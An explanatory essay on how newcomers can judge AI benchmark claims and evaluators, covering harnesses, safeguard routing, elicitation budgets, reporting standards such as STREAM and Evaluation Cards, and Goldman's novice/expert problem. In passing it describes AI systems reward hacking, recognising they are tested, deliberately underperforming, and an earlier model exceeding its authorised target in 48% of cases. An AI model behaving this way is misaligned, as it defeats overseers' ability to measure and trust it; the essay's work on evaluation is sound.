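# How newcomers can judge AI evaluations and the organisations that run them

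## What an AI evaluation claim says and why outsiders struggle to check it

An AI evaluation is a test or set of tests that someone runs on an AI system to support a claim about what the system can do or how it behaves. Developers publish results when they release a model, journalists repeat them, and governments use them to track what new systems might make possible. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. The result usually reaches the public as a single number.

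In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, makes an ordinary evaluation claim: the model scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific work. The same row lists 68.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 52.6% for Anthropic's previous model, Fable 5.1. The 74.6% score, although it looks like an exam mark, depends on many choices that the number doesn't show.

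### One score taken apart

The first part of the claim to check is the model. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to anyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. When a safeguard flags a question to Fable, a less capable Claude model often answers instead, so "Fable 5.2" is a combination of a strong model, a filter and a substitute model. This arrangement lowered the score little on this benchmark, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, but the difference can be larger. For the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, R&D World (2026) reported 84.3% for the public Fable and 88.0% for the restricted Mythos on a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, so it would be wrong to quote 88% for the publicly available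 product.

According to *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a leaderboard page from the data company Snorkel AI, the benchmark has 70 tasks in five domains, all taken from researchers' own work. With so few tasks, each is worth about 1.4 points, so Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra comes to between four and five tasks. A benchmark's name also may not identify exactly which tasks were used. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, a project to make scores traceable, followed a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" back to one subset, MATH-500.

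A model's score depends nearly as much on the harness as on the model itself. The harness is the software around the model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4% with OpenAI's own harness and 78.2% with Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's makers. Fable 5 gets 83.1% with Anthropic's harness and 80.4% with Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 therefore leads by 0.3 points when each model runs in its own company's harness, and Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points when both use Terminus 2. The margins of error are around two points either way, so neither lead is strong evidence that one model is better.

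Budget is the next thing to look for. Anthropic ran its models at the highest effort setting available, which means more computing and more generated text per task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes an example of how much this can change a result. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. Trying to draw out a system's best performance is called elicitation. A score obtained with weak elicitation may be a poor guide to what a determined user could get from the system.

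And who did the scoring? Anthropic tested its own models here, which makes this a first-party evaluation. A third-party evaluation is one that an outside body runs. For three other models in the same row, a reader can set the company's figures beside the outside leaderboard:

| Model | Anthropic | Snorkel AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 68.1% ±3.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | 58.7% | 63.3% ±3.3 |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 40.0% ±3.4 |

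The identical figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that both come from one run. The other two pairs differ in opposite directions. Anthropic gave one of its models a lower score than the outsiders did, so simple self-flattery doesn't explain the differences. Safeguards may account for some of the gap on Fable 5.1, because a science benchmark is likely to include biology tasks that the model may refuse, and an evaluator who counts refusals as failures will get a lower score. In the benchmark's launch results, Terminal-Bench ran three trials on each of the 70 tasks, 210 in all. No whole number of passes out of 210 gives Anthropic's 74.6% (156 gives 74.3%, 157 gives 74.8%), so Anthropic must have run a different number of trials or counted them differently. For its method, the company refers readers to the model report, also called a system card or model card, which developers publish with a model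 to give test results and safety findings.

The last part of a claim is the conclusion. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences", which is a broad conclusion to draw from a table of benchmarks, one of which has 70 tasks. Some claims are broader still. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. It also reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, against 48% for an earlier model without its production safeguards. The post introduces the model as the world's "most intelligent and aligned". Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by welcoming everyone to the era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence.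 OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A mathematics score is some evidence of this, but falls far short of measuring it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down a combined index of many benchmarks. The model came first overall and in mathematics, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

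### Test results, risk assessments and audits

Much of the confusion in public reporting comes from treating test results, risk assessments and audits as the same thing. A test result measures what share of a set of tasks a particular system passed with a particular set-up. A risk assessment is a judgement about harm that draws on test results, documents, interviews and assumptions about who might misuse the system. An audit checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, for instance whether staff ran the safety tests that company policy promised. Model tests may be only part of an audit.

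An evaluation result can't establish a risk without a further argument connecting the two. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the AI Security Institute called this step risk modelling, which means tracing a path from a measured skill, such as coding, to a real harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The details of that path affect how the test should be designed. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should be the kind an inexperienced person would write. The institute had also found that performance varied a lot between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area didn't mean low scores in the others. It thought the science was then too immature for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

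A single test result can support different claims. OpenAI separates three questions: what a system can do at its best, which system does better under equal conditions, and how well the safeguards hold. In the launch results for Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic's models ran with Claude Code and OpenAI's with Codex, each company's own harness. That setup is reasonable for comparing whole products, but it makes it hard to tell which underlying model is stronger.

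Model reports combine all of this in one document. The system card that Anthropic published for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. It contains benchmark scores, conclusions about chemical and biological risk, an overall assessment of alignment risk (the risk from the model itself acting against its developers' intentions), and sections on outside testing by the UK institute and a firm named Andon Labs. Those sections describe useful tests of particular capabilities, safeguards and behaviours. The tests are neither an approval of the model nor an audit of Anthropic, though a hurried reader could easily think the British government had approved the model.

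### Who runs the tests

Developers produce a large share of the headline numbers. Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence complained at a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Government institutes also test some models before and after release, and the UK's began building its team in November 2023. Independent research organisations, most of them set up as non-profits, run evaluations too. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by the time they take a human. Apollo Research looks for deception and deliberate underperformance, and Epoch AI, where Lee's analysis appeared, tracks capabilities across many benchmarks. Universities build benchmarks and study evaluation methods. Commercial firms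 such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run many tests on new models and publish rankings.

Readers can rarely compare an evaluation score with one reported by another party. Reuel and colleagues collected about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairings. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

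### Why an outsider cannot simply check

Outsiders can try to check a claim by running the test again, but they may not be testing the same model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, describes independent testers' attempts to measure Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters blocked some prompts or sent them to the weaker Opus 4.8, and in Claude Code the switch showed up only in a separate log. Vals AI got two scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8's answers were included, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when every refusal counted as a failure. Both scores are valid, since the first measures what a customer receives and the second measures what Fable 5 itself will answer. Anthropic could retune the filters at any time, and it had withdrawn the model by the time the article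 appeared, though it later restored access.

The scores published for the next version were similarly confusing. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 79.03% if tasks on which a substitute model helped count as failures. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports 91.4% for the same model and benchmark, about twelve points above the lower Vals AI figure.

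The test may also be secret, often for a good reason. If questions circulate, the answers may end up in a model's training data, or the model may look them up during the test. Either kind of contamination raises the score without any gain in ability. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles. To protect them, it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, because Anthropic required all users to let it store their prompts for 30 days. That left the public without a verified result. Secrecy can also make scores harder to compare. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 table shows figures for its own and OpenAI's models in the same row for one cybersecurity benchmark, but a footnote discloses that each lab's scores come from different tasks.

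Rerunning an evaluation to check a claim can also be expensive. Snorkel AI says the GPT-6 Astra run on those 70 science tasks cost $4,997. One run of ARC-AGI-3, in which agents have to work out unfamiliar games, cost $20,700 with Claude Opus 5 and $25,100 with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the cost at $26.54 for each task in the firm's general index. A newspaper could pay for one of these evaluations, but not for one to check every claim it prints.

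Even with enough money, an outsider would still need expert judgement to check an evaluation. They would have to notice reward hacking, where a system gets credit from the scorer by a shortcut instead of doing the task, and evaluation awareness, where a model recognises, or seems to recognise, that it is being tested. They would also have to ask about construct validity, which is whether the test measures what its name suggests. If a model judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) did the marking, they would have to check the judge too. This work requires specialists, but the specialists are the people whose claims the reader is trying to check.

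### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem, in which a layperson with no usable opinions of their own in the field must decide which of two disagreeing putative experts to believe. Goldman argues, against the earlier philosopher John Hardwig, that a layperson's trust in an expert need not be blind. He distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth the novice can't judge, from exoteric ones, which the novice can. In an AI evaluation, a claim that the harness drew out the model's full ability is esoteric, while a claim about who paid for the test is exoteric. Goldman lists five sources of exoteric evidence that bears on esoteric questions.

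One source of evidence is the experts' arguments. A novice can seldom follow them fully, but can sometimes see that one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman takes this as a fallible sign of greater expertise, and warns that a polished, quick speaker can give the same impression. In AI evaluation, the equivalent evidence is the published method and the evaluator's replies to critics. Some people think outsiders should base most of their trust on full reporting of this sort.

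Agreement from other experts is the source that Goldman treats most carefully, and he uses a little probability to do it. Let H be the claim, and suppose expert X endorses it. How far this should move the novice depends on a ratio: the chance that X would endorse H if H were true, divided by the chance that X would endorse it if H were false. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies by a further ratio:

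P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y repeats whatever X says, Y will agree with X whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Suppose X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the novice starts at even odds. X's endorsement raises the novice's confidence to 80%. Agreement from an equally reliable Y who worked independently would raise it to about 94%, but a Y who copied X would leave it at 80%. For AI claims, an independent Y would be a separate evaluator who runs the test again. Ten news stories repeating Anthropic's 74.6% count as one source because they all rely on Anthropic's figure.

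The principle behind this is that agreement without independence carries no weight. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman still seems right about copied benchmark scores. An editor who throws out figures that look wrong does add some evidence by printing one, but such an editor is more likely to print true figures than false ones, which already meets Goldman's condition for agreement to carry weight.

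The third source is the appraisal of experts by other experts, including formal credentials. AI evaluation has little of this. At the 2024 Stanford workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed out that there was no clear framework for telling which evaluators deserve trust, and in which areas. Proposals include accreditation, in which an authority formally recognises that an evaluator is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. Others would license independent verification organisations to check AI systems against set criteria.

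A layperson can find out about an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs by Friedberg and colleagues. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. For an AI evaluator, a layperson can similarly ask who pays it, who grants it access to the model, and who can delay publication. Goldman adds a harder case, in which a whole field shares a bias, perhaps because everyone in it benefits when its methods look strong. Counting how many experts agree does not help a layperson detect such a bias.

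Track record may be the best source of the five, in Goldman's view, because statements that only experts can check sometimes become ones that anyone can check. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An AI evaluator builds a comparable record when its earlier findings hold up after other people rerun them, or after the public has used the model for a while. Frequent releases make this harder. Anthropic put out Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, and people can lose interest in a score before anyone has confirmed it. Any record that does build up is evidence of the evaluator's general reliability and doesn't confirm a particular score.

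Goldman called his own conclusion mixed, and the sharpest reply to him, Levy's (2024) *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. Levy accepts that the five criteria track reliability and that people use them, but argues that using them well already takes expertise. His best example is independence. Scientists constantly depend on one another, and mostly should, but only someone inside a field can tell healthy reliance from herding. The criteria therefore help people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but do little for someone who has no idea whom to trust or who began by trusting the wrong side. In AI evaluation, this problem is most serious for arguments and agreement. If two firms run the same public tasks in the same harness, their results will share any faults in either, and a newcomer won't easily see how much that matters. The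 problem is less serious for a funding disclosure, or for a table in which two published figures for the same model are twelve points apart. A policymaker with no technical training can read those, but will probably still need to ask somebody which figure to believe.

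## The view that a full report lets readers judge for themselves

Supporters of reporting standards argue that people who can't rerun a test can still read the document that describes it. A policymaker without a biology degree can notice that a company has published a score but left out the number of questions, the margin of error and what score would have worried it. Seeing whether the information is there takes far less skill than judging whether it is right. In Goldman's terms, a good standard turns some esoteric questions about an evaluation into exoteric ones.

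Medical researchers have the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials, many social scientists register their plans before collecting data, and machine-learning conferences have used a reproducibility checklist since 2019. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) treats these practices as examples for AI to follow. It also lists companies that misled the public with selective evidence, such as Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

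Full reporting can help even people who never open the report, because specialists can use it to find problems on their behalf. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, it replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but nobody could sensibly compare o3's score with earlier scores without knowing exactly what OpenAI had changed.

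### How STREAM works

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Most of its eight authors work at research organisations such as METR, SecureBio and GovAI. They started with a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for analysing earlier reports, and revised their drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They chose this area partly because there seems to be more agreement about which levels of capability are dangerous than in many other areas.

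The standard has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | Example of what a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The misuse scenario that the test informs |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions and who wrote the answer key |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version and the safeguards active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
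| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Which of the 28 criteria apply depends on the test. Three apply only if people grade the answers, three apply only if a model does, and the baseline criteria depend on whether the developer also tested humans. A multiple-choice test with no human comparison therefore has to meet 19 criteria, and an open-ended test with one kind of grader and a human comparison has to meet 23.

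Each criterion has a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. A grader gives 1 point if the report contains the whole minimum and all or most of the rest, 0.5 if it contains the minimum but lacks other important information, and 0 if it falls short of the minimum. The grader repeats this for every chemical or biological test in the report, but can score the interpretation criteria once for all of them. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They award half points only to recognise a good-faith effort.

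Only the model report counts. If the academics who built a benchmark published human scores in their own paper but the company leaves those scores out of its report, the company gets no credit for them. This saves readers from having to search several documents, where details tend to get lost.

One criterion covers what a test score could show about risk. To reach the minimum, the developer must state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability. If the test isn't central to the safety assessment, the developer need only say so. Otherwise, for full credit the developer must give the score ranges that would be evidence for or against the capability, justify them briefly, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test. A developer that interprets the scores differently from the test's designers must also disclose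 that.

The standard includes an invented example of a good answer. In it, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Science undergraduates score 60% on the test, and its multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that does worse than the students is unlikely to have the skill. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence of danger and would lead to more testing. The developer adds that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most misuse would not involve. Even a journalist who knows no virology can tell from this answer that if the model scores 72%, the company can't cite the test as proof of safety. The company also can't change the threshold without readers noticing, because it registered the threshold in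 advance.

Several other criteria are just as easy for a layperson to check. Developers must report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether notable disagreements arose about what the results meant. McCaslin and colleagues regard a few hours or days as a sign of a hurried approach to risk. A similar rule requiring developers to report the number of runs would show how many trials Anthropic's Terminal-Bench-Science score was based on.

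### Other lists and what they leave out

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a much shorter format, a summary card. They designed it after reviewing 68 papers on reporting problems and sorting the problems into reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. The card lists the languages tested and, for each capability or safety result, the benchmark, the metric and the prompting method. It has no field for a margin of error or a human comparison. *EvalCards* also includes a way to challenge developers' claims, which STREAM lacks. Developers should name a team responsible for handling challenges and publish deadlines for replying.

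Dhar and colleagues searched the public documents for three models from late 2024 and early 2025 to see how much of a card an outsider could complete. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 benchmark scores but could not establish the metric or prompting method for any. Google's launch post mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave no concrete findings. The announcement of Qwen3 reported training on 119 languages but did not make clear which ones had been tested, and the team found no safety results for the version they examined. OLMo 2, an open model, had better documentation, but its safety results were given as one average over six datasets, so a reader couldn't tell whether it was weak in a particular area such as toxicity or bias.

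Government guidance has focused on how to run tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, presented a public draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Its practices are voluntary and mainly meant for technical staff, although NIST also invited comments from people who use evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

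NAAIMES, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, then built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, record every change they make while refining the prompts or scoring, and compare automated grades with human judgements on a sample of answers. A newcomer could ask an evaluator about any of these. However, it does not cover how to interpret results, which is where a newcomer needs most help. It also leaves tests of AI agents mostly to other documents, even though agent tests such as Terminal-Bench supply many of the headline scores.

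The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), lists the minimum a report should cover: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. It also gives an example of why a report should include uncertainty. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 89%, meaning the range of scores to expect with other, similar sets of questions, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

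In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI also lists what a report should include: the claim that the test supports, the content of the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity. The list is stronger than STREAM on those last points. The budget should cover attempts, time, cost and, where relevant, the expected cost per success, since an attack that works one time in twenty may still be worth trying if each attempt is cheap. For validity, evaluators should report how they looked for reward hacking, contamination, refusals and deliberate underperformance, and how any confirmed cases changed the score. STREAM has no separate criterion for reward hacking or contamination.

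Outsiders evaluate OpenAI itself, so the omissions from its closing list matter. The list has no item for statistical uncertainty, human comparisons, or the evaluator's financial and other ties to the developer. But OpenAI's interests sometimes conflict. It wants evaluators to draw out a model's strongest performance, which makes its products look both more capable and more dangerous. It also warns that testers can overstate a weakness in safeguards by giving the attacker too large a budget, a fair technical point that also suits a developer.

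### Evaluation Cards

All these lists depend on somebody filling them in. Reuel and colleagues point out that earlier documentation of this kind never became widespread, partly because it gave evaluators more forms to complete. Their Evaluation Cards (a different project from EvalCards) use software to gather published information and show readers what is missing.

To decide what a complete record should contain, the team registered a plan for a literature review in advance, then found 748 candidate papers, of which 52 met their conditions. Two reviewers independently extracted and sorted 730 recommendations from those 52 papers. The resulting framework covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, and later maintenance and publication. The team also interviewed technical and policy staff. The paper's June 2026 version has ten interviews and 101,843 evaluation results in its abstract,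 but twelve interviews and 101,955 results in its main text. Twelve is probably right, because the paper's list of interviewees has twelve entries. The two totals for results differ by about 0.1%, which does not affect the findings.

The software files every score under a path with up to five levels. The family is a group of related benchmarks, and the composite is a named collection that combines several benchmarks. Below these come the individual benchmark, the split (a part of it, such as the algebra questions) and the metric, which is the scoring rule. The GPT-5 score on "MATH" mentioned earlier has this path:

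MATH family → Artificial Analysis → MATH-500 → advanced maths → accuracy

Two results with the same label but different tasks or scoring rules get different paths, so nobody should mistake one for the other.

The software then computes four signals:

| Signal | What the software checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether a result comes with the basic settings needed to run the test again | Ignores hardware and some sources of randomness |
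| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark contain information | Counts documentation without judging the quality of the test |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries | Relies on what reporters declare about themselves |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% between set-ups or reporters | Uses one threshold for every test and ignores chance variation |

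The 28 fields are unrelated to STREAM's 28 criteria. For most tests, the only basic settings are temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of its output. Tests of agents also need a description of the plan and limits for the run.

Readers can choose between two views of the same record. The research view lists the missing settings and the differences in set-up behind conflicting scores. The summary view, which is the default, is for regulators and other non-specialists. It replaces a missing prompt setting with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also explains what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The policy staff the team interviewed wanted this kind of plain account because they have little time to piece together technical details. However, the team found these interviewees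 through its own contacts, and it has yet to properly study whether the summaries help people reach better judgements.

Unlike STREAM, Evaluation Cards set no pass mark. Reuel and colleagues want to make omissions visible and let readers decide how much they matter. Having no pass mark makes the cards easier to apply to thousands of results, but a policymaker who wants to know whether a report is good enough will get a clearer answer from STREAM.

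### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied the software to results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic reproducibility fields. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No record of an agent test included the plan or the limits.

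Results can lack basic settings even when the benchmark is well documented. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, has information in 26 of the 28 fields that describe a benchmark. Yet 98% of its 5,079 results lack a basic setting, because the people who ran the test didn't supply it or the database didn't capture it. Of GPT-5's 213 results, 202 have similar gaps.

Developers disclosed less than outside evaluators. The database had a report from each side for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic reproducibility fields, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6%. Independent evaluators therefore left out most of the information too, so a third-party score doesn't necessarily come with a full account of how it was produced.

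Median completeness was only 10.7%, or three fields out of 28. The software takes much of its information about a benchmark from a separate collection of cards, which a language model writes from papers and online repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card averaged 93% and the rest averaged 11%. The median benchmark has no card, so the 10.7% probably reflects gaps in the project's own collection as well as poor documentation. A benchmark with an excellent paper but no card could score as badly as an undocumented one.

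A similar doubt applies to the missing settings, because a company may have reported the temperature in an appendix without it ever reaching the database. The software also has to recognise the same benchmark under different names, and it did so correctly for only 77.4% of a sample of 200. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their database is incomplete and probably differs systematically from the results outside it. The broad finding still seems sound, since these omissions are so common that moderate errors wouldn't reverse it. The exact percentages are less reliable, especially as measures of how open developers are.

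The audit doesn't grade the model reports that companies publish, and the worked examples in the other two proposals offer little information about the reports of 2026. McCaslin and colleagues tested their scoring on several existing reports, and had five people score two of them to check that the wording was clear, but the finished scorecard they show is a stylised illustration. The three EvalCards cases are from 2024 and 2025. Someone assessing a current report may therefore have to score it themselves. STREAM's checklist is short enough for this, though the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is long.

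### Filling in the form badly

Companies can treat any checklist as paperwork. To prevent this, STREAM leaves out criteria with no clear value to outsiders and replaces vague questions with specific ones. A company asked how it developed its test can reply with general reassurance. It is harder to be evasive when asked whether the question-writers had relevant experience or whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key.

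Outsiders can check some criteria more easily than others. They can see whether a developer has given the number of questions. But a developer could meet the requirement to describe uncertainties by choosing a harmless one, and few outsiders would know. Some requirements apply only in certain circumstances, for instance if human participants had problems during the test. McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders often can't tell when a developer has ignored one of these.

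Reuel and colleagues also worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. They don't give letter grades, partly for this reason, but accept that they can't stop people misreading the numbers. ISED adds that very rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming.

Outright dishonesty is a harder problem, because a false entry in a reporting form looks exactly like a true one. Volkswagen, another case that STREAM cites, manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Defenders of reporting can reply that precise claims are easier to disprove than vague ones. If a company falsely writes that it ran a test ten times with no safeguards active, an employee, a regulator or a later evaluator could show that it didn't. But they would need access to the model or the records, which ordinary readers don't have.

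### What evaluators may withhold

Nobody in this debate wants everything published. ISED presumes openness but lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to hold back. Some test questions and answers contain dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon. Some findings explain how to get around a model's safeguards. Other test sets are harmless but need protection from contamination.

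Redaction can deal with part of the first problem. STREAM includes a mock question about modifying a pathogen, with the organism, the genetic target and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still distinguish it from a school biology quiz, because they can see that it requires a detailed protocol and a note gives its difficulty as the 54th percentile of the test.

Tiered disclosure is the usual proposal for material that evaluators can't publish in any form. ISED describes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more sensitive information under controls, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix the problem. STREAM lets a developer leave a sensitive detail out of its public report without losing points if it gives that detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that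 party's attestation in the report.

The real disagreement is over who decides what is sensitive, and what the public gets in place of the withheld information. OpenAI makes its whole list of reporting items "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and the list doesn't require an independent party to confirm that those concerns are genuine. Confidentiality could cover commercial secrets as well as dangerous knowledge. STREAM also allows companies to keep proprietary methods out of a public report, but it calls for someone outside the company to have seen what was left out. This is a much better arrangement for a reader who has to rely on the result.

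Relying on attestation weakens the view that readers can judge for themselves. Elicitation is often the hardest part of a dangerous-capability test to assess, and McCaslin and colleagues accept that a developer may sometimes be unable to prove its effort was serious without details it can't publish. In such cases, the public reads an institute's statement that the elicitation was adequate. Readers then have to trust the institute, so they still face the problem of deciding which experts to believe. The statement is still useful, particularly if it specifies what the institute saw and concluded. A statement only that the developer "consulted" a government body provides far less assurance.

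Keeping test questions secret protects a test's validity by avoiding contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the test. ISED suggests publishing some questions and reserving others. If a model does much better on the published questions than on comparable reserved ones, it has probably seen the published questions or something close to them. Evaluators disagree about how many to reserve. ISED argues that the share must be large, since developers can use even a partial release to generate similar questions for training. It proposes that impartial outside bodies keep the reserved set.

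### A full report of a bad test

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the biggest limitation of their standard is that a report can satisfy every criterion even if its evaluations are badly flawed. They warn against using the score to decide whether a model is safe. Suppose a company tests for dangerous biological knowledge with 48 multiple-choice questions, and reports how it wrote and checked them, which model it tested, how many times it ran the test and how human experts did. The report could be accurate and complete even if the questions have little to do with the skills an attacker would need. Results on multiple-choice tests may not even closely track results on open-ended ones.

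A specialist might see this at once, but most policymakers wouldn't, and the extra detail could make the test look more impressive to them. They could read that two graders agreed closely, with a good statistic for agreement, and not realise that both had followed a poor marking scheme.

The best reply is that specialists can find such faults only if the company reports what it did. STREAM asks for an example question, a justification for using the test and a list of its main limitations, which make a weak test easier to expose. Laypeople then benefit from the criticism and from seeing whether the company can answer it. But this works only if a competent critic reads the report and publishes an assessment, ideally before anyone acts on the company's conclusion.

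The standards are therefore more useful for ruling claims out than for confirming them. A newcomer has good reason to give a reassuring score little weight if the company doesn't disclose which version of a model it tested, or whether safeguards were blocking the answers. Even if the company discloses everything, the newcomer knows only that a specialist could assess the work, and still has to find out whether one has.

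## The view that a result earns trust when others can repeat it

A newcomer who can't assess a method can still check whether a second group, working separately, got the same answer. For example, two evaluators with different staff and funders might publish scores of 71% and 72% for the same model. If both had made mistakes, the mistakes would probably have differed, and so would the scores. Goldman's arithmetic supports this reasoning, provided that the second evaluator really worked independently.

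Independence is easier to establish here than in most disputes between experts. Levy worried that only insiders can tell healthy reliance on colleagues from herding, but a journalist can ask an evaluator whether it ran the test itself or took the figure from the company. Identical scores are sometimes a hint that a figure was copied, as with the 68.1% that both Anthropic and Snorkel AI list for GPT-6 Astra. A slightly different second score, such as 66.7%, would have been better evidence that someone had run the test again.

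### What counts as repeating a test

People use "replicated" for several activities. One is rerunning the original code and tasks on the same model. This can expose an invented or mistyped score, and it shows how much the score varies by chance, but it also repeats any bug in the code.

Rebuilding a test means setting it up from scratch, following its published description. If the rebuilt test gives a different score, the description probably left out something that affects the score.

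A group can also test the same claim with a different method. If a company says its model can find security flaws in software, outsiders might choose different programs and have human experts check the results. Agreement is most valuable here because the two tests share few faults. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since the tests may be measuring different skills.

### One model, two harnesses

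*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from 2023 in which LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, had two very different scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model scored 63.7 with HELM, a harness from Stanford, and 48.8 with lm-eval-harness, another popular harness. A harness can read the letter that a model writes as its answer, or it can calculate which of the listed answers the model gives the highest probability, and these methods don't always pick the same option. Both scores were valid, but comparing LLaMA's 48.8 with a rival's HELM score would have been misleading.

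*Every Eval Ever* is a shared format and public database for evaluation results, and it keeps both scores, each labelled with its harness. It also contains a recent case in which the choice of harness changes which model comes first. On CORE-Bench Hard, where AI agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus scored as follows:

| Model | With Claude Code | With CORE-Agent |
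|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |
| Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |

An evaluator who used only Claude Code would report that the newer model was 35.6 points better, while one who used only CORE-Agent would report that it was 8.9 points worse.

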